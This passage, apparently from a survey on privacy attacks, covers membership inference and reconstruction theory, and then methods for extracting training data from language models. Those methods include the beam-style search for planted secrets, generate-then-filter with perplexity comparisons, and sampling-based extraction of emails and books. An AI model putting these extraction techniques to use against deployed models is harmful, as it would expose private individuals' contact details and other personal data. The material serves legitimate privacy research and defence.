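The search takes many queries because a membership test only checks complete records. After a "no", the attacker can't tell whether the candidate was wrong in one bit or in four hundred. Searching would be easy if the attacker could instead ask whether any training record begins with a given string of bits. The attacker would start with 0 and 1, keep the strings that got a yes, extend each by one bit in both ways, and ask again. With ten training records, at most ten strings get a yes in each round, so each bit takes at most 20 questions. Recovering all ten records would take at most 400 questions if they were 20 bits long, and fewer than 16,000 if they were 784-bit images.

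Testing membership can be easy even when reconstruction is infeasible. Suppose an owner publishes a cryptographic hash of each record, a fixed-length code that is easy to compute but that no one knows a practical way to reverse. Anyone can test a candidate record by hashing it and checking whether the result is on the list. If the records are 20 bits long, an ordinary computer can hash every possibility in about a second and recover them all. If the records are 128 random bits and the hashes are 256 bits long, the hashes almost certainly determine the records, so an unbounded adversary can still recover them. But the search could take up to 2^128 trials, which is too many for a time-bounded adversary.

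### How accurate the test would have to be

Unlike a hash comparison, a membership test on a trained model makes mistakes. In the last row of the table, there are ten true records and about 10,500 false alarms, so only about one flagged candidate in a thousand is a true record. Testing fewer candidates does not improve this proportion, because it reduces the true records and the false alarms by the same factor. The test cuts the number of candidates about a hundredfold, which provides fewer than 7 of the record's 20 bits.

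More computing power may not help an attacker tell true records from false alarms. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which it cannot help. Each record consists of random bits, which the owner divides into pairs. The owner then publishes whether the two bits in each pair are equal. The attacker tests a candidate by checking whether its pattern of equal and unequal pairs matches a published one.

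For ten records of 20 bits, this test flags every true record and has a false-positive rate of just under 1%. Each published pattern fits 1,024 possible records, so the ten patterns together fit about 10,000. All records that fit a pattern are equally likely, and even an unbounded adversary can expect to get only half the bits of a record right.

An attacker testing 2^20 candidates needs a false-positive rate below about one in a million to expect less than one false alarm, and below about one in 100 million to be 99% sure of having none. Levi and Dagan use the same calculation in their 2026 reduction, where the permitted rate shrinks faster than the number of candidates grows. Rates this low are hard even to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, someone would have to run the test on about three million known non-members without a false alarm.

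With 2^784 candidates, the membership test's false-positive rate would have to be below 2^−784, or about 10^−236, for the attacker to expect less than one false positive. To be 99% sure of having none, the attacker would need a rate of about 10^−238. No experiment could confirm such a rate, so the attacker would need a mathematical proof. An unbounded adversary who could run all the tests would still need this accuracy.

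Many of the false alarms would probably be close to real training images. Each 784-bit image has 784 neighbors that differ in one pixel and 306,936 that differ in two, and a test based on how well the model fits a candidate may not distinguish them from the original. An attacker willing to accept a near miss could use a coarser list, but covering all possible images would still take more than 2^400 candidates even if up to a tenth of the pixels could be wrong.

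Wen and colleagues reject membership inference as a way to reconstruct images. They write that it could work if the attacker had a perfect test and a collection containing all the training images. But no existing test is perfect, and without such a collection the attacker would have to try every combination of pixels, which they call impractical. They knew of no one who had tried reconstruction this way.

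They are right about searching through pixels, but their two conditions are stricter than many attackers need. They define reconstruction as recovery of the whole training set, but extracting even a few private photographs can do serious harm. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 photographs that includes five of the ten training images, and a test with 60% recall and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. The attacker can expect to find three training images with about one false alarm, even though the list is incomplete and the test is far from perfect.

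An attacker who already knows part of a record also has fewer candidates to test. Yeom and colleagues study this case, called attribute inference, where the attacker wants the rest of the record. How much a membership attack loses when it is turned into an attribute attack depends only on the number of possible values for the missing part. If the attacker knows 17 of a person's 20 yes-or-no answers, eight candidates remain, and a membership test with a 1% false-positive rate has about a 7% chance of accepting any of the seven wrong ones. They also built an attribute attack from a membership attack and tried it on real data. It often beat an earlier attack designed for attribute inference, and by a wide margin when the model fitted its training data much better than new data.

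### What counts as reconstruction

It is debatable whether picking a record out of a list the attacker already has counts as reconstruction. Kaplan and colleagues raise this question about attacks based on fingerprinting codes, which were originally a way to trace pirated digital content. Researchers have used these attacks to argue that accurate models must memorise their training data. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the attacks are really membership inference, because they take a candidate record and decide whether it was in the data.

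A small example shows how much easier membership inference can be than reconstruction. Suppose 101 people each have a record of 10,000 fair coin flips, and the owner publishes the exact average of each column. In a typical column, about 54% of the people share the more common value. A member's record therefore agrees with the majority in about 5,400 columns, while an outsider's agrees in about 5,000. Each figure varies by about 50, so a threshold of 5,200 separates members from outsiders almost perfectly. An attacker without a candidate record to test can do no better than guess the majority value in every column, which gets about 54% of a member's bits right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

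Kaplan and colleagues prove a similar result for the distribution behind many fingerprinting attacks, in which each column has its own random frequency of 1s. If there are enough columns, then with high probability no attacker who sees only the exact averages can produce a string that agrees with any record on more than 96% of its bits. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing time. The attacker can tell from the averages how many people have a 1 in each column but not which people, because every arrangement within a column is equally likely.

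This protection depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has n − 1 of the records can again find the last one by subtraction, and one who has a short list containing the training records can often pick them out. In the example with paired bits, suppose there are ten images of 784 bits each and the attacker has a list of about ten billion random candidates that includes all ten. The chance of flagging even one wrong candidate is about 10^−107, so the attacker recovers the whole training set. Kaplan and colleagues ask whether such an attacker extracted the images from the release, since the images were already on the list.

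They answer this by measuring how surprising the record would have been to the attacker beforehand. The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, so a record that is one of two equally likely candidates has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a random 784-bit image has a surprisal of 784 bits. An attack counts as a reconstruction only if, given the attacker's side information, the record keeps at least a fraction ξ of the surprisal it would have without that information. The attack's output must also match the training data more often than it would match a fresh dataset from the same source, which excludes trivial successes like the Mona Lisa.

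Kaplan and colleagues show that, under this definition, publishing averages with a little noise prevents reconstruction whatever side information the attacker has. Each column needs only its own differential privacy guarantee with a small constant ε. The guarantee for a whole record is much weaker because the values of ε add up, so 0.01 per column becomes 100 over 10,000 columns. An ε of 100 gives no useful protection against membership inference. To resist membership inference on these data, the number of records must grow as a power of the number of columns, which is not required to prevent reconstruction.

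The argument is convincing for fingerprinting attacks, where the candidate supplies nearly all the information in the output. The line is less clear for an attacker with a long list of candidates. An image picked from ten billion equally likely candidates had a surprisal of about 33 bits, far more than one bit but a small fraction of 784 bits. Whether this counts as a reconstruction depends on ξ, and Kaplan and colleagues concede that their choice of comparison is somewhat arbitrary. The attacker may also know the data distribution rather than a list of records. Levi and Dagan recover complete records in a learning problem to which fingerprinting attacks apply, but their attacker helps to design the distribution.

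Kaplan and colleagues say that their definition is not a definition of privacy. Whether an owner can rely on it depends on what would harm the people in the data. Balle and colleagues give the example of a model trained on photographs that people shared privately on a social network. Membership of the network may be public, so the main danger is that someone recovers the photographs. In a study of patients with a rare disease, membership itself is secret, so preventing reconstruction would not be enough.

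## Mean estimation: recovering records from an exponentially large domain

If the records are small black-and-white images, an attacker with an excellent membership test still has 2^784 candidates to search. In November 2026, Levi and Dagan looked for learning problems in which an attacker can avoid this search. They prove a general reduction in which an attacker who may choose where the training data come from, and who has a good enough membership test, can recover records from a list whose length grows only as n², where n is the number of training records. They also claim an extension to data with exponentially many possible records. The general reduction is sound. The proof of the extension has serious gaps, but its method of avoiding the search works on simple models.

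Levi and Dagan wanted to know whether an owner who only wants to prevent reconstruction needs a guarantee as strong as differential privacy.

### Learning the direction of a mean

The example comes from stochastic convex optimisation, a simplified model of machine learning in which theorists can work out how much data a task needs. A learner (any training algorithm) receives n independent records from an unknown distribution and publishes a vector θ̂, which serves as the trained model. A loss function measures how badly a vector fits a record. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The excess risk r is the learner's expected loss on a new record minus the lowest expected loss that any permitted vector achieves.

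Mean estimation is one of the simplest problems of this kind. Imagine d yes-or-no questions, with each answer written as +1/√d or −1/√d, so that every record is a vector of length 1. The loss is −⟨θ, z⟩, where the inner product ⟨θ, z⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the model θ and the record z and adds up the results. If the records have mean μ, the best vector of length at most 1 points in the direction of μ, and the excess risk of θ̂ is

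‖μ‖ − ⟨θ̂, μ⟩.

We call a learner accurate if, for every data distribution, its excess risk is at most r with probability at least 1 − τ. This takes about 1/r² records, regardless of how many entries each record has, because the average of n records typically lies within 1/√n of the mean. For example, an excess risk of 0.01 requires about 10,000 records.

The excess risk of differentially private learners grows with dimension. Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, show that the lowest excess risk such learners can achieve is about 1/√n + √d/(εn), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 10,000 records, d = 1,000,000 entries in each and ε = 1, the second term is 0.1, ten times the excess risk a non-private learner can achieve.

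### Why an accurate model reveals membership

As in the coin-flip example, an attacker can use a plain average to test whether a candidate record was in the data, here by taking the inner product of the candidate with the average. With 100 records of a million random entries each, a training record scores about 0.01 and a fresh one typically around 0.0001.

Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that every accurate learner, whether or not it uses averaging, has some distribution on which a membership test succeeds. They draw each coordinate of the mean μ at random between −12r/√d and 12r/√d. An accurate model must point roughly towards μ, and the learner gets information about μ only from the training records, so the model must be correlated with them.

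Their test gives each record z the score

score(z) = Σ_k w_k θ̂_k (z_k − μ_k), with w_k = (144r² − dμ_k²) / (1 − dμ_k²).

A fresh record has an average score of zero, because its deviation from the mean is independent of the model. A fingerprinting lemma shows that the training records' scores add up to twice ⟨θ̂, μ⟩, on average over the random choice of μ. The average length of μ is at least 4r, so an accurate model has an average ⟨θ̂, μ⟩ of at least 3r − 2τ. The training scores therefore add up to at least 6r − 4τ on average, which is at least 2r if τ is at most r. The n training records then score at least 2r/n each on average, and the test flags any record that scores at least half of that, r/n.

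The test would find only one record if that record accounted for the whole total. Attias and colleagues rule this out by showing that the squares of the scores very probably add up to at most a constant times r⁴. If n numbers have sum T and their squares have sum Q, at least (T − r)²/Q of them are r/n or larger. With T = 2r and this bound on Q, the test flags at least on the order of 1/r² records. An accurate learner needs about that many records, so one that uses no more data than necessary exposes a constant fraction of its training set.

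If n = 1/r², the fraction of training records that the proof guarantees recovering is at most about 1 in 800, although the simple test above finds nearly all the records in a plain average. The theorem also requires d to be at least of order n² log n, so that chance correlations with fresh records stay below the threshold.

An owner with far more data than the task needs can expose a smaller share of it. Attias and colleagues show that a learner can pick about 1/r² records, up to a logarithmic factor, and ignore the rest. If the owner has a hundred times as much data as the task needs, 99% of the records have no influence on the model. As with the database that answered from a random half of its records, this does not protect the people whose records the learner used.

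Voitovych and colleagues identify how accurate a learner can be before this exposure begins. For a range of convex problems, any learner that uses its data efficiently must expose a constant fraction of its records to a membership test if its excess risk is more than a logarithmic factor below what a differentially private learner can reach. In the example with 10,000 records, the threshold is near 0.1.

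This is not true of all learning problems. Voitovych and colleagues consider thresholds, a classification task in which the learner must find the cut-off separating "yes" numbers from "no" numbers. No differentially private learner can solve this task in general, yet some learners solve it while exposing only a tiny fraction of a large training set. The failure of differential privacy therefore does not mean that membership inference must succeed.

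*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows that randomly projecting a model into fewer dimensions and compressing it can turn a learner that memorises its data into one that does not, with comparable generalisation error. But generalisation error is the gap between performance on training data and on new data, and a model can have a small gap while performing badly on both. If the compressed learner were also accurate on every distribution, it would still memorise its data on at least one of them.

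Fingerprinting lemmas also underlie many lower bounds on the error of differentially private algorithms, as *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) notes. Levi and Dagan wanted to use such results to recover whole records.

### Testing a short list

Their general reduction applies to any learner and any kind of data. It is a game in which the attacker has unusual powers:

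1. The attacker designs a family of data distributions, indexed by a parameter, and a rule for drawing the parameter at random. In mean estimation the parameter is μ.
2. Chance fixes the parameter. The attacker learns it and draws a list of N = n²/τ candidate records from the matching distribution.
3. The owner draws n training records uniformly at random from this list, with repeats allowed, and trains a model. The learner sees the training records but not the list.
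4. The attacker sees the model, tests every candidate on the list and outputs those that the test flags.

When the training data come from the list, the membership test must have an average recall of at least q, where q is much larger than τ, and a false-positive rate of order τ²/n². Levi and Dagan prove that the attacker then outputs only true training records with probability 1 − O(τ), where O(τ) is at most a constant multiple of τ, and recovers on the order of qn of them on average.

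The proof first shows that the n training records are probably all different. Each newly drawn record differs from the earlier ones with probability at least 1 − n/N = 1 − τ/n, so all n records are different with probability at least (1 − τ/n)^n ≥ 1 − τ.

False alarms are also unlikely. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the individual candidates' chances (the union bound). There are n²/τ candidates, each with a chance of order τ²/n², so the sum is of order τ.

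The test flags at least qn training records on average. A repeat or a false alarm occurs with probability of order τ, and at worst the attacker then loses all n records. This lowers the average by at most a constant times τn, which is small compared with qn because τ is much smaller than q.

Suppose n = 100, τ = 0.1 and the hidden constants are 1. The attacker tests 100,000 candidates with a false-positive rate of one in a million, and can expect 0.1 false alarms. If the test has 60% recall, the attacker recovers about 60 of the 100 training records. Repeated draws reduce that number by only about 0.05 on average. For 1,000 training records and τ = 0.01, the list would grow to 100 million candidates, and the permitted false-positive rate would fall to one in ten billion.

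The attacker in the earlier reduction made a single random guess. Here, the attacker makes the support small enough to test every element of it.

In mean estimation, the test of Attias and colleagues meets the conditions if the attacker draws the list from the hard distribution they define. As long as no candidate repeats, n records picked from this list are n independent draws from that distribution, so the learner's training data look the same as they would without a list. The remaining candidates are fresh draws that had no influence on the model. The test's false-positive rate on fresh records shrinks exponentially as the dimension d grows, so it is below τ²/n² when d is large enough. A polynomial-time attacker can therefore recover, on average, a constant fraction of the training records from any accurate learner trained on about 1/r² records.

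But most of each record comes from the attacker's own list. Picking one candidate out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits of information, while a record in the plain-average example had a million entries. Kaplan and colleagues would call this membership inference. An attack would have to extract much more of each record from the model to answer their objection.

### Decoding a category instead of listing it

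Levi and Dagan's extension is meant to recover records from an exponentially large domain. It replaces each candidate on the list with a category that contains exponentially many records. They compare the categories to short descriptions of images, such as "plumber eating spaghetti". There are not too many such descriptions, but a vast number of images fit each one.

The attacker builds each category as follows:

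1. Pin a small random set of entries to fixed values, chosen so that the distribution as a whole has mean μ.
2. Divide the other entries at random into d^(1/4) blocks.
3. Admit every record that has the pinned values and a single sign throughout each block, except the two records in which all blocks have the same sign.

A category then has 2^(d^(1/4)) − 2 members. Each training record is drawn by picking one of the n²/τ categories at random and then picking one of its members at random. Two training records rarely come from the same category, for the same reason that draws from the list rarely repeat.

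Suppose a record has 12 entries. A category might fix entry 1 as plus and divide the rest into the blocks {2, 5, 9, 12}, {3, 4, 7, 11} and {6, 8, 10}, with all entries in a block sharing a sign. The three block signs then determine the whole record, so the category has six members after the two exclusions. If the model's values on the first block are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, they add up to 0.5, and the attacker guesses plus for all four entries. The attacker then guesses the signs of the other two blocks in the same way.

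For every category, the attack constructs a candidate record. It fills in the pinned entries, which the attacker knows, and gives each block the sign of the model's weighted total over that block. It outputs the candidate if it passes the membership test. Most categories contain no training record, and the test is meant to reject the candidates decoded for them.

A simple calculation shows that the decoding works for a plain average. With n = 100, τ = 0.1 and d = 10^16, each category has 10,000 blocks of about 10^12 entries. In each entry of the average, one training record contributes 1/100 of its value, while the other 99 together typically contribute ten times as much. When the entries in a block from the record's own category are added up, its contributions all have the same sign, and those of the other records mostly cancel because their blocks are different. The record's contribution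 to the sum is then about ten times as large as the rest combined, so the sign of the sum is almost always right. The decoded record has an inner product of about 0.01 with the average, compared with about 0.001 for the output from an empty category, so the test can distinguish them.

| Attack, with n = 100 and τ = 0.1 | Possible records | Candidates tested | Bits needed to specify a record |
|---|---|---|---|
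| List of candidates | 100,000 | 100,000 | about 17 |
| Categories, with d = 10^16 | about 100,000 × 2^10,000 | 100,000 | about 10,017 |

The attacker tests no more candidates than before, but now also gets from the model about 10,000 bits of each record that were not on any list. This works because each unknown bit is repeated about 10^12 times in the data. Without such repetition, nearly half the guesses would be wrong, as they were for columns of independent coin flips.

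Levi and Dagan claim that the same attack works against every accurate learner, not only one that averages. By their theorem, if n is of order 1/r² and d is large enough, the attack exactly recovers on the order of n training records with probability 1 − O(τ), in time polynomial in n, d and 1/τ.

The dimension d must grow roughly as n^8, where n is the number of training records. Equal entries within a block make chance correlations larger, so d must exceed the block size, about d^(3/4), by a factor of n² times a logarithm. Thus d^(1/4) must exceed n², up to the logarithm. Doubling n multiplies the required dimension by at least 256. Even without the logarithms and constants, each of 100 training records would need 10^16 entries, or 1,250 terabytes at one bit per entry.

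The learning problem, the random choice of μ, the weighted score, its threshold and the bound on the total score of the training records come from Attias and colleagues. Levi and Dagan add the general reduction, the categories, the decoder and a false-alarm bound for records whose entries are not independent.

### What the attacker has to know and choose

Few real attackers can design the distribution of the training data and learn its exact mean. Levi and Dagan examine which of these abilities the attack needs in their appendices.

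They argue that the attacker doesn't need the exact mean if it has fresh samples from the same source. The samples provide an estimate of μ, and any sample from a category reveals that category's pinned values. The number of samples needed is polynomial but can be far larger than the training set. In the example with 100 training records and d = 10^16, estimating the mean takes on the order of 100 million samples, and collecting the pinned values takes more than a million.

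The attacker has to choose the distribution separately for each learner, at least at ordinary sample sizes. If everyone knows in advance that the data will come from a particular distribution with mean ν, the owner can work out the best vector before collecting any data. Levi and Dagan describe a modified learner that averages the training records and checks whether the average is within 2c/√n of ν, where c = 1 + √(2 ln(1/τ)). If it is, the learner publishes the vector computed in advance. Otherwise it trains as usual.

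For every distribution, this learner's excess risk is at most 4r with probability at least 1 − 2τ, provided it has at least 9c²/r² records. If r = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, it needs about 14,700 records. When the data come from the expected distribution, or from any other whose mean is within c/√n of ν, the check almost always passes, and the published vector then reveals only that the records passed. So no single public distribution can expose the training records of every accurate learner.

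Results of this type therefore show that, in the worst case, a learner that is accurate on every distribution must be vulnerable on some distribution. As Levi and Dagan acknowledge, this does not imply that a particular model trained on particular data is vulnerable. An owner whose data look nothing like the hard distribution may be safe, but can't use the learner's general accuracy guarantee to show it.

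The search becomes large again when the data are continuous. If entries can take any value, no finite list can include every possible record, so the attacker must settle for a close approximation. Levi and Dagan suggest testing a grid fine enough to have a point near every possible record. The grid grows exponentially with the dimension, so this is feasible only when the dimension is low, but their membership test needs a high dimension, a problem they leave open.

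### Gaps in the proof for large domains

As stated, the theorem about categories applies to no learner, because it allows at most 1/(13,824r²) training records and an accurate learner needs more. The scores of an accurate learner's training records add up to at least 2r on average. The weights in the score are at most 144r², and the deviations of n independent records from their mean add up to a vector whose average length is at most √n. The total score is therefore at most 144r²√n on average, so it can reach 2r only if n is at least 1/(5,184r²). For r = 0.001, the theorem allows at most 72 records, but an accurate learner needs at least 193.

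Raising the cap would not be enough, because the categories do not have the intended mean. Only pinned entries can move a coordinate's mean away from zero, and the construction pins each entry with probability r/√d in each category. A coordinate's mean can therefore reach only about r/d, while the proof needs values up to 12r/√d. In the example with 100,000 categories and d = 10^16, each category pins at most a tiny fraction of the entries, and over 99.99% of the coordinates have a mean of exactly zero.

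All the distributions in the family thus have nearly the same mean, so with ν = 0 and enough records, the modified learner from the appendix publishes the same fixed vector for every distribution and reveals almost nothing. Pinning entries more often, with probability at least 12r, would allow the means to match. But the pinned entries would then contribute too much to the score for the proof's bounds on decoding errors and false alarms to hold.

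The proof also extends the bound on training scores to the new distribution by comparing only the means, although the underlying fingerprinting lemma assumes independent entries.

The false-alarm bound applies only to a fresh record, chosen independently of the model, but the decoder chooses the signs in each category that best fit the model. In the example, this amounts to searching 2^10,000 records and testing only the best fit. That record's score can be much higher than a typical fresh record's, so the attacker needs a bound on the highest score in the category.

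Some accurate learners would also make the decoder fail. A learner could mix into its output a small vector with the same positive value in every entry, raising the excess risk by at most r. If n is a large enough multiple of 1/r², this can make the total positive in every block, and the decoder then gets every negative block wrong. An attacker who expected this could compare the blocks with one another instead of with zero. However, the theorem states that a single algorithm works against every accurate learner, and other learners might require other corrections.

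These gaps do not affect the general reduction, which tests an explicit list, or the calculation for the plain average. It is still unknown whether every accurate learner is vulnerable to an efficient attack when the training records come from an exponentially large domain.

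## Text recovered from language models

Levi and Dagan's decoder works out a record piece by piece, so the attacker doesn't have to test complete records one at a time. Language models offer a similar shortcut because they compute how a partial text is likely to continue. A model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and assigns each possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the probability of the whole passage. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually high probability suggests that a passage was in the training set.

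### Planted secrets

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured this effect by planting secrets in training data. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model that predicts one character at a time. Then they computed the probability of the same sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs from it in one digit.

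Their measure of memorisation is called exposure. If R is the set of possible secrets, and the planted secret is in k-th place when all of them are sorted by probability, then

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ k.

For nine-digit numbers, log₂ |R| is about 29.9, so the number ranked first has an exposure of about 30. A number ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 20, and one in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1. Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the list.

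Exposure also measures how well the model's probabilities work as a membership test. A test that flags every number at least as probable as the planted one flags a fraction 2^(−exposure) of all candidates. At an exposure of 30, this is about one in a billion, so the test flags only the planted number.

### Searching the likeliest beginnings first

Even when the model assigns the secret a higher probability than any other candidate, a brute-force attacker has to score every candidate to find it. This is feasible for nine-digit numbers, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that scoring all 10^16 possible credit-card numbers would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor. Always choosing the likeliest next digit is much faster but can miss the secret. In their experiment, the likeliest digit after the opening words was 0, but the planted number began with 2.

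Their solution was a shortest-path search:

1. Start with the opening words and no digits.
2. Take the most probable string found so far and compute the probability of each way to extend it by one digit.
3. Repeat until the most probable string is a complete number.

Suppose the model gives 0 a probability of 0.3 as the first digit and 2 a probability of 0.2. The search extends 0 first. If every digit is equally likely after 0, each resulting two-digit string has a probability of only 0.03, so the search extends 2 next. If 8 follows 2 with probability 0.9, the string 28 has a probability of 0.18 and becomes the most probable candidate. Adding a digit never makes a string more probable, so once a complete number is the most probable candidate, extending an unfinished string cannot produce a more probable one.

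This search took about 100,000 model queries for the planted nine-digit number, compared with a billion for brute force. Elsewhere, the paper gives a figure of 10,000 queries for highly exposed secrets.

The search is fast because the model's probabilities roughly indicate whether any training record begins with a given string. They do so only for secrets that the model has memorised. Otherwise all beginnings look about equally likely, and the search has to visit nearly all of them. In tests on nine-digit secrets, extraction always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates can exceed the true maximum of 30 because they come from a fitted curve.)

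Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets that nobody had planted. They trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails a US regulator had released. Within a few hours, the search recovered three of the ten credit-card and social security numbers they examined. One was a social security number with an exposure of 32. The search did not recover a credit-card number with an exposure of 36, because there are 10^16 possible card numbers and only a billion possible social security numbers. At the same exposure, far more candidates rank above a card number than above a social security number.

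Memorisation was much weaker in Smart Compose, Google's autocomplete system for email. Even a secret that the researchers inserted 10,000 times among billions of word sequences reached an exposure of only 10.

Differentially private training almost removed the effect in the small model. With ε = 0.65, exposure fell from 31.0 to 1.1, while the model's error on new text (its test loss) rose from 1.17 to 1.69. Surprisingly, exposure was only 2.8 even with ε = 10^9, which gives no meaningful guarantee, and the test loss was then 1.26. A little noise was enough to defeat this attack, and it reduced accuracy much less than a guarantee against every attacker would. But exposure measures only one way of using the model, and Carlini and colleagues note that better guessing strategies may exist.

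### Generate, then filter

Attackers often don't know what form a secret takes. The vocabulary of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, allows about 10^235 different strings of 50 tokens. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, then used membership scores to pick out the samples most likely to be training data.

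The first step, generating text from the model, replaces the search over all strings. The model draws one token after another at random, according to its probabilities. Once the text has reached the opening of a passage, the chance that the rest follows is the product of the remaining tokens' probabilities. If each of the next 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, all 50 appear about once in 194 tries (0.9^50). At 10% each, they appear about once in 10^50 tries. The number of tries needed to find a passage therefore depends on how well the model has memorised it and how often the output reaches its opening, not on how many other strings are possible.

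The model's output mixes training text with new text, so the attacker needs a membership test to tell them apart. The simplest score is perplexity, which is low when the model gives the tokens of a sample high probabilities on average. Perplexity alone produces many false alarms, such as one phrase repeated over and over. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of predictability, such as the text's compressed size or its perplexity under a smaller version of GPT-2. Repetitive text is predictable by both measures. Text that has low perplexity under GPT-2 but compresses poorly is more likely to come from the training data.

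The researchers generated 200,000 samples in each of three ways: from no prompt, with extra randomness in the first few tokens, and from short snippets of web text. They ranked each set by six scores and chose 100 high-scoring samples per ranking, 1,800 in total. They searched the web for the text of these samples, and OpenAI compared them with the training data. Of the 1,800, 604 contained distinct memorised text. The table gives the number of memorised samples per 100 for three of the scores.

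| Score | No prompt | Extra randomness at the start | Web snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with a smaller GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |

For samples generated without a prompt, an attacker who uses perplexity alone has to check about 11 candidates for each success. Comparing perplexity with the sample's compressed size reduces this to fewer than two. That reduction in work is tiny compared with the reduction from generating 200,000 samples instead of trying every string.

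Most of the memorised text was harmless, such as news headlines and software licences, but 16 samples contained the contact details of private individuals. Some of the text appeared on only one web page, usually many times. One random string of 87 characters appeared ten times on one page and nowhere else in the training data.

Anyone who can search the training data can check a model's output against it and does not need a membership test to filter that output. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) compared generated text with training datasets and found 50-token copies in a sample of a billion generations from four families of models. Within a family, larger models produced more copied text.

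How much text an attacker recovers also depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-2 continued the prompt "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of π, but it produced 799 correct digits when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159". Carlini and colleagues concluded that their simple prompts had missed much of what GPT-2 had memorised.

### Counting the tries

Until recently, researchers usually measured memorisation with one attempt per passage. They gave the model the beginning of a training passage, generated a continuation by taking the most likely token at every step (greedy generation), and checked whether it matched the true ending. Greedy generation always gives the same output for the same prompt. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) instead ask how many random attempts an attacker would need to recover the ending.

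Let p_z be the probability that one try produces the exact ending. All of n independent tries fail with probability (1 − p_z)^n. To succeed at least once with probability p, the attacker needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

In one example, greedy generation reproduced the first 36 tokens of an ending correctly, then went wrong because the next true token was only the second most likely. Repeating greedy generation would never produce the full ending. Random sampling produced it with probability 16.2%, so the expected number of tries is 1/0.162, or about 6. For a 90% chance of success, the attacker needs 14 tries, since log(0.1)/log(0.838) is just over 13.

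| Chance of success per try | Expected tries until the first success | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | about 6 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.5% (50 tokens at 90% each) | 194 | 135 | 446 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | about 69,000 | about 230,000 |

Anyone who already has the passage can compute p_z without repeated sampling, by running the text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the ending. This takes little compute for researchers and model owners, but an attacker looking for unknown text still has to generate it.

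Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. Greedy generation extracted 1.3% of them from a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from one with 12 billion. With enough random tries, the models could produce up to 9.04% and 16.07% of the emails, respectively, but reaching these limits would be impractical because some emails would take a very large number of tries.

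With enough tries, a model might also produce a passage it was never trained on, so Hayes and colleagues repeated the measurement on emails outside the training data. The smaller model had a 90% chance of producing the ending within 500,000 tries for 0.3% of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Most of the extracted text was therefore probably memorised. The comparison is imperfect because the unseen emails came from a collection used to study spam, which may be harder or easier to predict than office correspondence.

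By this formula, extraction will probably fail if the model's owner limits each attacker to well below n queries. For the smaller Pythia model, random sampling needed more than 169 tries to extract as many emails as one greedy attempt, when the attacker wanted to be 99.9% sure of each passage. As with database queries, the limit has to cover cooperating users as a group. It can't protect a model whose weights are public, since anyone who downloads them can generate as much text as their computers allow.

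The same calculation works for other kinds of language model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in a text over several steps. The calculation multiplies together the probability of each correct token at the step where the model fills it in.

### Whole books

Average extraction rates can hide works that a model has memorised almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. At every tenth character of each book, they prompted the model with 50 tokens of the text and computed the probability that the model would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000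 tries.

In Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages met this standard, but such passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages that met a threshold of 50%, or two expected tries each, still covered 43% of the book. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, coverage was below 0.4% at every threshold and in every model.

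Longer prompts sometimes extracted much more of a book. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Coverage of other books hardly changed, so a long prompt doesn't make every passage extractable.

Cooper and colleagues checked their threshold of one in 1,000 on books published after Llama's training. In one such novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in 10^16. This is so far below the threshold that chance is not a plausible explanation for the extracted passages. They also tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. It reproduced passages from one of the books, but these were famous quotations from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which it had probably learned elsewhere. Extraction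 can therefore show that a text was in the training data without showing which document it came from.

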